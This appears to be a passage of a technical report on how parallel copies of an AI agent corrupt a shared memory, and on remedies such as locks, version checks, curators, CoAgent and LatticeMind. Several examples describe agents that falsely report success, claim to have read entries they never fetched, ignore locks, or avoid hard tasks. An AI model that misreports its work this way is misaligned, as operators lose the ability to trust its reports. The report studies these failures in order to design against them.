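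Many stale reads do no harm. In 600 runs on software tasks, again with a separate entry for each agent, an AI judge rated every result coherent, whether or not the check was on. In a later paper, Khan tested how stale values affect single decisions by giving a model the same context with either the old or the new value. When the model set the priority of a support ticket, it decided differently with the new value in 150 of 200 cases.

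The effect also depended on the agent's role. In some cases from earlier runs, an agent had read an entry before anyone filled it in. According to an AI judge, the missing text changed the outcome in all 43 of these cases for reviewers, 18 of 33 for engineers and none of 100 for editors writing a new definition. A fork that checks other forks' work therefore seems to be at greater risk than one that writes something of its own.

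Work based on a stale read can also remain after the original mistake is corrected. Khan had one agent write a plan, a second act on it, and a third decide whether to withdraw it. The third agent withdrew the plan in 120 of 600 sessions. The second agent's result stayed in the store every time unless the software also removed whatever depended on the plan. In the shop, correcting the line about the cache would similarly leave fork A's rewritten code in place.

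### Writes that are wrong only together

The shop has two backup servers, and at least one must always be running. The shared notes list both as running. One fork reads that B is running, so it shuts down A to save money. At the same time, another fork reads that A is running and shuts down B. The forks then update separate lines to "A: stopped" and "B: stopped". Both lines are true and neither fork has overwritten the other's, but the shop has no backup server running.

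If the forks had worked one after the other, in either order, the second would have seen that only one server was left. Database engineers call this failure *write skew*. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines it as a rule violation that no single writer, acting on its own view, could have caused.

Write skew is harder to prevent than a lost update. According to *TOKI*, software can stop a lost update by checking whether two writers have changed the same item. That check would miss the conflict over the two servers, because each fork changed a different line. To prevent write skew, the software has to guarantee that the result is one the forks could have produced by taking turns.

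A later reader may not notice the problem either, because every line in the notes is correct. To find it, the reader has to know the rule about backups and compare both lines with it. If an engineer knows the rule but never wrote it down, the notes will look fine to the reader.

### Contradictions in separate files

One copy of an agent writes "the cache is ruled out" in its notes on the server, while another writes "the cache is the cause" in its notes on pricing. Software that looks for conflicting edits finds none, because each copy added a new line to a different file. The next instance will believe whichever file it opens, and will discover the contradiction only if it reads both and notices that they conflict.

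Khan distinguishes these conflicts of meaning from conflicts that software can detect by comparing versions. For instance, a file can contain both "use PostgreSQL" and "use DynamoDB", which are different databases, without any technical fault. S-Bus does not try to catch conflicts of meaning.

Preventing overwrites can even make contradictions more common. In 180 trials, four agents wrote to the same entry about a subject such as an investment portfolio. One might set shares at 65% of the portfolio and the next at 60%. An AI judge found contradictions in all 90 results when S-Bus protected writes, compared with 77 of 90 without protection. Khan hadn't compared this judge's ratings with those of human experts, but the increase makes sense because more of the agents' contributions survived, including conflicting claims that would otherwise have been overwritten.

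### False corroboration

Suppose all five forks inherit the note "the cache is ruled out", which rests on a single flawed test, and none of them checks it. Each writes a report on its own part of the investigation and mentions in passing that the cache isn't the cause. A later reader finds the original note and five reports that repeat it, and could mistake them for six independent findings.

The same thing can happen over a series of restarts, but parallel reports are more convincing. A reader who sees entries from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday may suspect that the later writers copied the earlier ones. Five forks that report within the same ten minutes have all copied the notes they started from, but their reports seem independent because the forks can't easily have copied each other. Even if each fork had tested the cache, five agreeing results would be much weaker evidence than five independent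 ones, because the forks share the same weights.

There is a little evidence that agents pass on confidence in this way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found substantial evidence. This is a single case, and the agents worked in sequence rather than in parallel, so it shows only that readers can skip the check that would expose false corroboration.

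### Who is "I"?

After an ordinary restart, the note "I have emailed the supplier" is still roughly true of the new instance, because it has taken over the job from the instance that sent the email. When five parallel copies share the memory, the note is true of only one of them and doesn't show which one.

A shared note such as "I emailed the supplier" can lead a fork to skip work or repeat it. If each fork has to ask the supplier about a different product, a fork that takes "I" to mean itself may think it has already asked its question. If one email was enough, a fork that finds no trace of it in its own context may decide the note is wrong and send another. Khan points out that software can't take back an email or payment once an agent has sent it.

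Unfinished plans cause more trouble. If the agent's notes contain "I will email the supplier next" when the software copies the agent, all five forks inherit the plan. The supplier may get five emails, or none if each fork leaves the job to the others. A note like "I am halfway through changing the settings file" is worse, because all five forks may try to finish the same edit.

A fork might also be more inclined to believe a note written in the first person. Some models rate work higher when it is labeled as their own, although in other tests such labels made little difference. The words "I checked the cache" could act as such a label for every fork that reads them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

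Replacing "I" with a name would show who had done what, but forks might still duplicate work, because they have the same weights and read the same notes. A surprising result from one S-Bus experiment may reflect this. Four agents worked on one shared entry, and an AI judge found the final text faulty in 40.6% of runs when all of them kept up with the latest version, but in only 29.1% when one worked from an old copy. Khan attributes this to the up-to-date agents all proposing fixes for the same step, while the one with the old copy worked on something else.

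### How S-Bus reconstructs what an agent has read

To detect a stale read, software has to know what an agent read before it wrote. Agents don't reliably report this, so S-Bus works it out from their requests to the server:

1. Every entry has a version number, which goes up by one with each write.
2. When an agent fetches an entry, the server logs the agent, the entry and the version.
3. When the agent submits a write, the server compares the versions in that agent's log with the current ones.
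4. If any of those entries has changed, the server rejects the write, and the agent has to read again and redo its work.

In Khan's example, one agent reads that the project uses PostgreSQL and writes a script for changing the database. Meanwhile, another agent switches the project to SQLite. The log lets the server reject the script, which is now for the wrong database, even though the two agents wrote to different entries.

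The log misses anything an agent knows without having fetched it. In one set of tests, when agents referred to entries, they had fetched only 26.1% of them in the same step, and mostly relied on the earlier conversation. The log also keeps fetches from earlier steps, so it covered 99.8% of the entries that agents claimed to have used. But an AI judge rejected 32% of these claims and a human judge rejected 49%, so Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

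This gap matters especially for forks. If the software pastes the starting notes into each fork's context, the fork never fetches them and the server has nothing to log. A full-history fork also starts with everything its parent read, but those fetches are in the parent's log. These limits follow from the design, but Khan didn't test either kind of fork.

The table applies the design of S-Bus to the five examples, assuming that each fork fetched its notes from the server.

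| Failure | Example | Would S-Bus reject a write? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost update | Budget shows 60 instead of 30 | Yes, the second one |
| Stale read | Fork A relies on the old cache line | Yes, when fork A submits its work |
| Jointly invalid writes | Both backup servers stopped | Yes, the second one, if that fork fetched both lines |
| Contradiction without collision | Two files disagree about the cache | Only if a fork had fetched the other's file before it changed |
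| False corroboration | Five reports repeat one test | No, because the inherited line never changed |

The server checks a fork's write to the notes, but the fork may already have acted by then. If it has stopped server B, rejecting its line "B: stopped" doesn't restart B.

### How often these failures happen

*S-Bus* cites *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) for its claim that consistency errors account for 23–31% of failures in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. The cited paper doesn't support that claim. Cemri and colleagues studied seven frameworks, not including LangGraph, and none of their 14 types of failure is called a consistency error. Their three broad categories are system design (44.2% of failures), misalignment between agents (32.3%) and checking of the work (23.5%). The last figure falls within the quoted range, but it doesn't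 measure conflicting writes.

By contrast, Khan's later paper, from June, notes that none of the 14 types corresponds to the failures it studies. It also reports that a detector for stale reads found none in the 600 logs that could be converted, out of 1,242 agent logs published by Cemri's team. Few of those logs showed agents reading and changing the same entries, so most of the systems had little opportunity to fail in this way.

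Stale reads occur easily when agents share entries. Khan ran six small programs modelled on standard examples for developers. Only one gave its agents a shared workspace, and stale reads occurred in 90 of its 100 sessions, even though the agents took turns. The other five programs had no stale reads in 500 sessions. Forks that write to one set of notes are in the same position as the agents that shared a workspace.

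Nobody has a reliable rate for how often parallel copies of agents damage a shared memory in everyday use. Khan found 34 outside projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with reports that mentioned LangGraph's error for simultaneous writes to one entry. That count is a minimum, because a silent overwrite produces no error message to search for.

### When a write becomes visible and what a reader does with it

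Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, divide the problem of consistency into two parts. The first is *visibility*, or when an agent's write reaches the other agents and in what order they see several writes. The second is how a reader reconciles entries that conflict or are out of date. Computer designers have precise rules for the order in which processors see each other's writes. Yu and colleagues argue that agents need similar rules, but that these are harder to specify because agents mix evidence with plans in their notes and seldom record what depends on what.

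Lost updates, stale reads and the two stopped servers are problems of visibility. Each fork would probably have acted correctly if it had seen the other's write in time. Frequent updates help, but they don't solve these problems completely. Letta gives every agent the current text before each step, and Khan thinks this is why no stale read persisted there. Most of the additions still disappeared, because the agents wrote during the same step.

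A record can also show events in the wrong order. LangGraph's standard component for running tools starts all the tool calls from one turn at the same time. Khan tested it with simulated database-setup tools whose delays varied. In 24 of 33 turns with several calls, the actions finished in a different order from the one the model had requested. In some of these turns, the software sent customers to a database that didn't exist yet. The list of results returned to the model always showed the requested order, so an agent that checked it would have found nothing wrong.

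Forks' notes can still contradict or falsely corroborate each other even if every write is visible immediately. A reader may see both "the cache is ruled out" and "the cache is the cause" and not know which to believe. With the five agreeing reports, it has to find out how many tests produced them. A faster or better-ordered memory can't settle either question, because the answer depends on how each fork reached its conclusion.

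## Ways to settle conflicting entries from parallel copies

When forks write to one memory, the software has to stop them from erasing each other's work, and someone has to decide which fork is right when their entries disagree. Most methods borrowed from databases solve only the first problem. They can bring the shop's budget to 30 after one fork spends 30 and another spends 40, but they can't show whether the cache is causing the wrong prices.

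### Five ways to share a memory

A *lock* lets only one fork at a time use an entry. The fork takes the lock, reads the budget, writes the new figure and releases the lock. The next fork reads 70, spends 40 and writes 30. Locks cause little delay when forks hold them briefly, but an agent may think for minutes between reading and writing. If five forks each hold the file for five minutes, the last one waits 20 minutes to start. Two forks can also block each other permanently if each holds an entry the other needs, which is called a *deadlock*.

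A *version check* lets all the forks read and work freely, but refuses a write if the entry has changed since the writer read it. S-Bus is an elaborate example. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers, describes a simpler one, in which the writer sends a fingerprint of the text it read. If the stored text no longer matches, the writer has to read the entry again and retry. In the budget example, the fork that tried to write 60 would find 70 in the file and write 30 instead. Version checks add almost no overhead when forks rarely touch the same entries, but forks have to redo a lot of work when they often do.

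With *separate branches*, each fork works on its own copy of the files, and the software merges the copies later. Programmers work this way so that nobody has to wait. Git, their standard tool for merging, reports a conflict if two branches change the same line, so it would stop at a budget of 70 in one branch and 60 in the other. Neither figure is right, because each leaves out the other fork's purchase. If each fork had added a line for its purchase instead, Git could keep both lines and the total would be correct, since the order of the purchases doesn't matter.

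In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out several limits of merging. Two sets of changes can merge without a conflict and still produce a program that doesn't run. A reviewer who tries to fix this has to guess from the merged code what each author intended. Many things agents work on, such as a live database, can't be copied and merged at all.

With a *curator*, forks only submit reports, and a single agent changes the memory. The curator receives "spent 30" and "spent 40", subtracts both from the budget of 100, and writes 30. It also reads both claims about the cache, so it may notice that they conflict. However, every fork inherits the curator's mistakes, and every update has to wait for it. Until it processes the reports, the file still shows a budget of 100, so another fork could overspend.

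Anthropic's Dreaming process curates memory between sessions. According to *Dreams*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, Claude reads the old memory and up to 100 transcripts, then writes a new memory in which the latest value replaces any contradicted entries. The old memory stays intact so that the operator can compare the two. In the shop, this works if the correction about the cache came last, but if another fork later repeats the inherited line in its report, the latest value is wrong. With the guide's sample instruction, Claude would also ignore one-off debugging notes, which in the shop could include the evidence about the restart.

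Finally, the software can *keep both entries* with their sources and dates and let the reader judge. A reader who finds both lines about the cache then knows that they conflict. But every reader has to resolve the conflict again, and may pick the wrong entry. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, assistants that searched a full store of old conversations gave an outdated value more than half the time.

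| Approach | Budget | Contradiction about the cache | Other failures it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | 30 | Both lines remain, in separate files | Stale reads and the double server shutdown, if forks also lock what they read |
| Version checks | 30, after one fork redoes its sum | Both lines remain | Stale reads and invalid combinations of notes, if the check covers everything a fork read |
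| Separate branches | A conflict to resolve, or 30 if forks list purchases | Both lines remain | Silent overwriting |
| One curator | 30, if forks report purchases | The curator chooses | Lost updates, and false corroboration if the curator traces the reports |
| Keep both entries | 70 and 60, or 30 if forks list purchases | Each reader chooses | Lost updates, and false corroboration if entries name their sources |

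Three of the approaches require forks to record what they spent rather than what they think is left. A purchase remains a fact whatever the other forks do, while a balance is a conclusion that may be out of date. Similarly, "loaded 100 pages without restarting the server" is a better entry than "the cache is ruled out" because it records what the fork did rather than what it concluded.

### Repairing a plan instead of starting over

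Databases handle conflicts by making a program wait or restart. Both waste little time when a job takes milliseconds, but a lot when it takes an agent an hour. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent on the idea that a language model, unlike an ordinary program, can identify which of its steps a conflict affects and redo only those.

The goal is *serializability*. A parallel run is serializable if there is some order in which the agents could have taken turns that would have produced the same outcome and shown each agent the same things on its turn.

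In their main example, the agents break this rule although neither makes a mistake. A faulty update has left three services on a computer cluster running bad software. Agent A lists the services and starts repairing them. Meanwhile, agent B sets up a "canary", a trial copy of one service that will later receive a small share of real traffic. Agent B copies the bad software before agent A repairs it, and agent A misses the copy because it has already made its list. Both agents report success, but the canary still has the bad software. If the agents had taken turns, the canary would have ended up with the good software whichever went first.

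CoAgent handles such cases as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the software gives each one a fixed place in an order.
2. When an agent reads something, it sees the changes made by agents before it in the order, but not by those after it.
3. Most changes take effect immediately, but each comes with a prepared way to undo it. If changes arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes and reapplies them.
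4. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the later agent gets a message with the new value. It decides whether the change matters and repairs only the steps that depended on the old value.

Having the agents act in a fixed order prevents endless corrections. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y and another must set y to half of x, with both numbers starting at 8. If each agent reacted to every change by the other, they would keep halving the numbers forever. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and they stop.

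Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone. CoAgent holds these back until every earlier agent has finished.

Lyu and colleagues tested the system on ten pairs of tasks, half office work and half cluster repairs, and ran each pair ten times. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model. The table shows the average speed across all ten pairs, then the results for the canary.

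| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Time for the canary example | Correct result for the canary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1× | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | about 1.5× | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks | 1.04× | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Version checks with a full restart | 0.93× | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, because agents read widely at the start and locked much of what the others needed. Version checks forced an average of 0.95 restarts per run and used 1.83 times as many tokens as having the agents take turns, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many. In the canary example, agent B received a message that the service's software had changed, then corrected one setting, completing the repair 6.4 seconds after agent A's change.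 Under version checks, agent B threw away about 32 seconds of work and started again.

CoAgent failed in five of its 100 runs, each time because an agent misjudged whether a message mattered to its task. That rate is low for a cheap model, but each task involved only two agents and conflicts that the researchers built in by hand. Five forks that share long notes would have more to keep track of. Like S-Bus, CoAgent covers only what agents read through its tools, so it would probably miss the notes a fork starts with.

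The final budget is correct under CoAgent. Both forks read 100, and the first writes 70. The second receives a message that the balance is now 70 and changes its figure from 60 to 30.

The conflict over the cache is harder to settle. Suppose fork A is rewriting the price code because it believes the cache is ruled out, and fork B corrects that line. If B is earlier in the order, A receives the correction and can drop the rewrite. If A is earlier, CoAgent hides the correction from it, and A finishes its useless work. The run is still serializable, because A would have done the same if it had worked alone before B started. If the forks write opposite conclusions in separate files that neither of them reads, CoAgent sends no message. The serializability guarantee assumes that each agent would do its task correctly if it worked alone, which isn't true of an agent misled by its notes.

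### Deciding which claim to trust

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of conflict that need different treatment. In a *credibility conflict*, two entries make incompatible claims about the same fact, as with the cache. In a *coordination conflict*, two plans are each reasonable but can't both go ahead, such as two software releases booked for the same hour. Choosing one entry over the other makes sense for the cache, but it would make less sense for the two forks that each shut down a different backup server, since either shutdown would have been fine on its own.

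Each entry in LatticeMind has a status: proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. A simple program checks for clashes such as overlapping bookings, and a language model then classifies the conflicts that need judgement. If two claims disagree about a fact, the better-supported one becomes the current entry and the other stays in the memory with its new status. If two plans collide, the system keeps both and prompts the agents to plan again. Zhou and colleagues mainly tested how the system handles facts, and they don't present its handling of plans as proven.

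The main test used 75 questions from ConflictBank, a collection in which sources contradict each other. Each question had three sources, and a separate agent extracted the claims from each. The researchers removed names such as "authoritative source" that would have given away the answer. Every method used Qwen3-Max as its only model.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| LatticeMind | 97% |
| One agent reads all three sources | 63% |
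| Majority vote | 61% |
| A judge picks an answer | 60% |
| Debate between agents | 45% |
| Merge without settling conflicts | 32% |

The model was the same throughout, so the gain came from the procedure. On a smaller set of 50 questions, accuracy fell from 96% to 84% without the checking program and to 82% without the model's decisions. Only the second drop was statistically significant.

This result may not carry over to forks. LatticeMind evaluated the claims partly by using clues in each source's text, such as citations, dates and document type. Two forks of one agent write in the same style and start from the same notes, so their entries may contain fewer such clues.

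In a separate study on software projects, Zhou and colleagues gave each kind of evidence a fixed score. A code change scores 60, an observation of the settings 45, an observation of the running program 40 and a person's note 12. Support from a saved code change adds 40. These scores would give the wrong answer in the shop. The settings file, which suggests the cache is off, would score at least 45, while the server's start time, which suggests it is still running, would score 40. Settings are usually good evidence about a program, but not when the program hasn't read them yet.

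This version of LatticeMind scored 0.83 on questions about invented project histories, compared with 0.70 for the best summary. On histories adapted from a real project, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a single summary, apparently because its fixed categories missed details that the summary kept.

Some contradictions disappear once agents record where each entry applies. "The cache is off" may be true of the shop's test server and false of its live server. LatticeMind therefore compares two claims about a project only if they concern the same branch of the code and the same environment.

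In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) model each entry as its content, the agent that wrote it, who may see it, its place in time and where it came from. They tested their own commercial service, MemClaw, without comparing it to another system.

Margalit and colleagues tested a memory system by writing pairs of contradictory facts to it, such as two different regions for the same service. When the system accepted both entries, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases, usually within about six seconds. But it detected only 49% of the contradictions overall, because a filter meant to block duplicates had already rejected 206 of the 400 entries. Contradictory sentences often differ by a single word, so the filter treated many of them as duplicates. Repetitive wording in the test data also contributed to the rejections,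 and the researchers couldn't tell how much each cause mattered.

In the shop, such a filter might reject the correction "the cache is not ruled out" as a duplicate of the original line. Even if the filter accepted the correction, the service would select it over the original because it is newer, not because it is better supported.

Recording where each entry came from is more useful against false corroboration. Margalit and colleagues created 50 chains of four linked entries, in which an observation led to a hypothesis, then a fix, then a check of the fix. They could trace every chain back to its start and correctly identify every writer. With links like these, a reader could see that five reports about the cache all go back to one test. In this experiment, however, the testing program supplied the links. Forks would have to record for themselves that they took the claim from their starting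 notes.

Limits on who may see an entry were harder to enforce. At first, any agent in the same organisation could use an entry's ID to open it, even if it belonged to another team and the agent's permissions should have prevented this. The service fixed the fault the next day, and all 36 later attempts to open entries this way failed. In the original test, search also returned the protected entry in 72 of 164 attempts.

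Anthropic's memory stores keep a simpler history. Every change creates a version that shows who made it and when, though Anthropic may delete older versions after 30 days. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that the log identifies the agent and session an entry came from. An operator can use this to find the transcript behind an entry such as "the cache is ruled out", if the transcript still exists.

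### What large coding projects tried

Carlini used locks only to divide the work on the compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git made one of them pick another. Each agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and removed its claim. No agent was in charge. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Claude could generally resolve them.

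This worked while there were many separate tests to fix. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because that was in effect one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to work, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. GCC also provided an outside standard of correctness, so the agents didn't have to argue about whose fix was right. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and these needed a further search.

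Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried several of the same approaches on a larger scale. Its agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the earliest design, in which agents of equal rank chose tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

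Cursor then switched to version checks, which were simpler and more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No rule about writing could have fixed that, because nobody was responsible for the project as a whole.

The company therefore divided the roles. In the final design, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, planners split up the project and create tasks, and can hand part of their area to further planners. Workers don't communicate with each other. Each completes one task in its own copy of the code, then sends its planner a handoff that includes its findings, its concerns and anything it did differently from the plan.

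Cursor also tried a single "integrator" that checked all the work and resolved conflicts. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck, as a curator can on a large project, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. The planners still act a little like curators, but each one covers only part of the project.

Cursor's system ended up accepting some errors. When Cursor required every change to be perfect, one small mistake could stop everything, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. With looser rules, the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin suggests giving a separate version of the code a final round of fixes before release.

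Accepting some errors may be a good policy for code, where a broken program tends to fail a test that another agent will soon run. A false note gives no such signal, so a project could accept errors in its code while still being strict about notes that rule out a possible cause. Cursor told agents to rewrite their working notes frequently instead of adding to them, which prevents old entries from piling up but can also remove true ones.

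These accounts come from companies that sell such agents, and neither compares its final design with the alternatives in a controlled test. In both, though, agents could work in separate copies and resolve most merge conflicts. Carlini kept locks for claiming tasks, while Cursor dropped them after they failed at the same job. One possible reason for the difference is that Carlini's agents used a separate small file for each task, while Cursor's agents all had to wait for one shared file.

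### A fresh instance as the judge

If two forks disagree about the cache, the software could give both entries to a fresh instance to decide between them. The fresh instance has an advantage over either fork because it isn't judging its own earlier work. In the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 rated its own patches far more accurately in a new context than in the conversation where it had written them.

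But the judge has the same weights as both forks. Suppose the model fails to think of the restart in four out of five runs. If the judge sees only the two verdicts and works through the question again, it is in effect another fork and will be wrong 80% of the time. Adding judges makes this worse. If three vote, and their answers to this question vary independently, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

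*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes the effect more generally. The 2026 paper looks at how often a source's mistakes become the reader's own. For a limited number of possible answers, this comes to

ε × Σ ν(v) · u(v)

where ε is how often the source is wrong, ν(v) is the share of its errors that consist of the wrong answer v, and u(v) is the chance that the reader adopts v. Suppose a fork is wrong 10% of the time. If its mistake is one the judge finds convincing and would adopt 60% of the time, the fork misleads the judge in 6% of cases. If the mistake is one the judge would adopt only 10% of the time, the figure is 1%. Forks of one model probably make the kind of mistake that the judge finds convincing.

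Measurements suggest that asking the same model again adds very little. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) had models approve or reject items in four subject areas. When one model judged the same items several times, the estimated correlation between its underlying judgements had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority vote of three judgements was barely better than a single judgement.

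A model from another company may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers made errors about as similar as those of judges from the same provider. The study of product labels, however, found a clear benefit from changing model families. The benefit seems to depend on the task, so an operator would have to measure it.

A better argument for the fresh judge is that when forks disagree, at least one of them may have noticed what the others missed. If fork B wrote that the server started before the settings changed, the judge only has to understand why the start time matters, which is much easier than thinking of the restart by itself. In the LatticeMind test, Qwen3-Max was right 60% of the time when it picked one of the agents' answers and 97% when the system made it settle the conflicting claims first. But the sources' mistakes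 weren't the model's own, so the test can't show how well the model would judge between its own forks.

The evidence the judge receives may therefore matter more than whether the judge is fresh. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends comparing the evidence at the points where lines of reasoning diverge, instead of counting answers or judging whole transcripts. This suits forks well because their notes are identical up to the moment of copying. For the cache, the software could show the judge that one fork relied on the old line and the other looked up the server's start time.

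If the server is still available, the judge should run a test. For the cache, changing a product's price and reloading the page would be enough. Any instance, including either fork, could do this, and the result would count for more than another opinion. A judge is most useful when nobody can repeat the test or when the forks disagree about what the result means.

To test whether a fresh instance is a good judge, researchers would need real disagreements between forks of a current frontier model, on tasks where an outside test later shows which fork was right. They could give each disagreement to a fresh instance of the same model, an equally capable model from another company, and one of the original forks. Each judge would see either the conclusions alone or the evidence from the point where the forks diverged. The baseline would be choosing the newer entry.

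The most informative cases would be those where most copies of the model get the answer wrong. If the fresh instance did as well on these as the other company's model, the shared weights would matter little for settling disputes. If it did well only when given the evidence, the operator could keep the same model as judge but would have to make the forks record what they saw. If it sided with the wrong majority even then, the operator would need a different model or a test on the server to settle the question.
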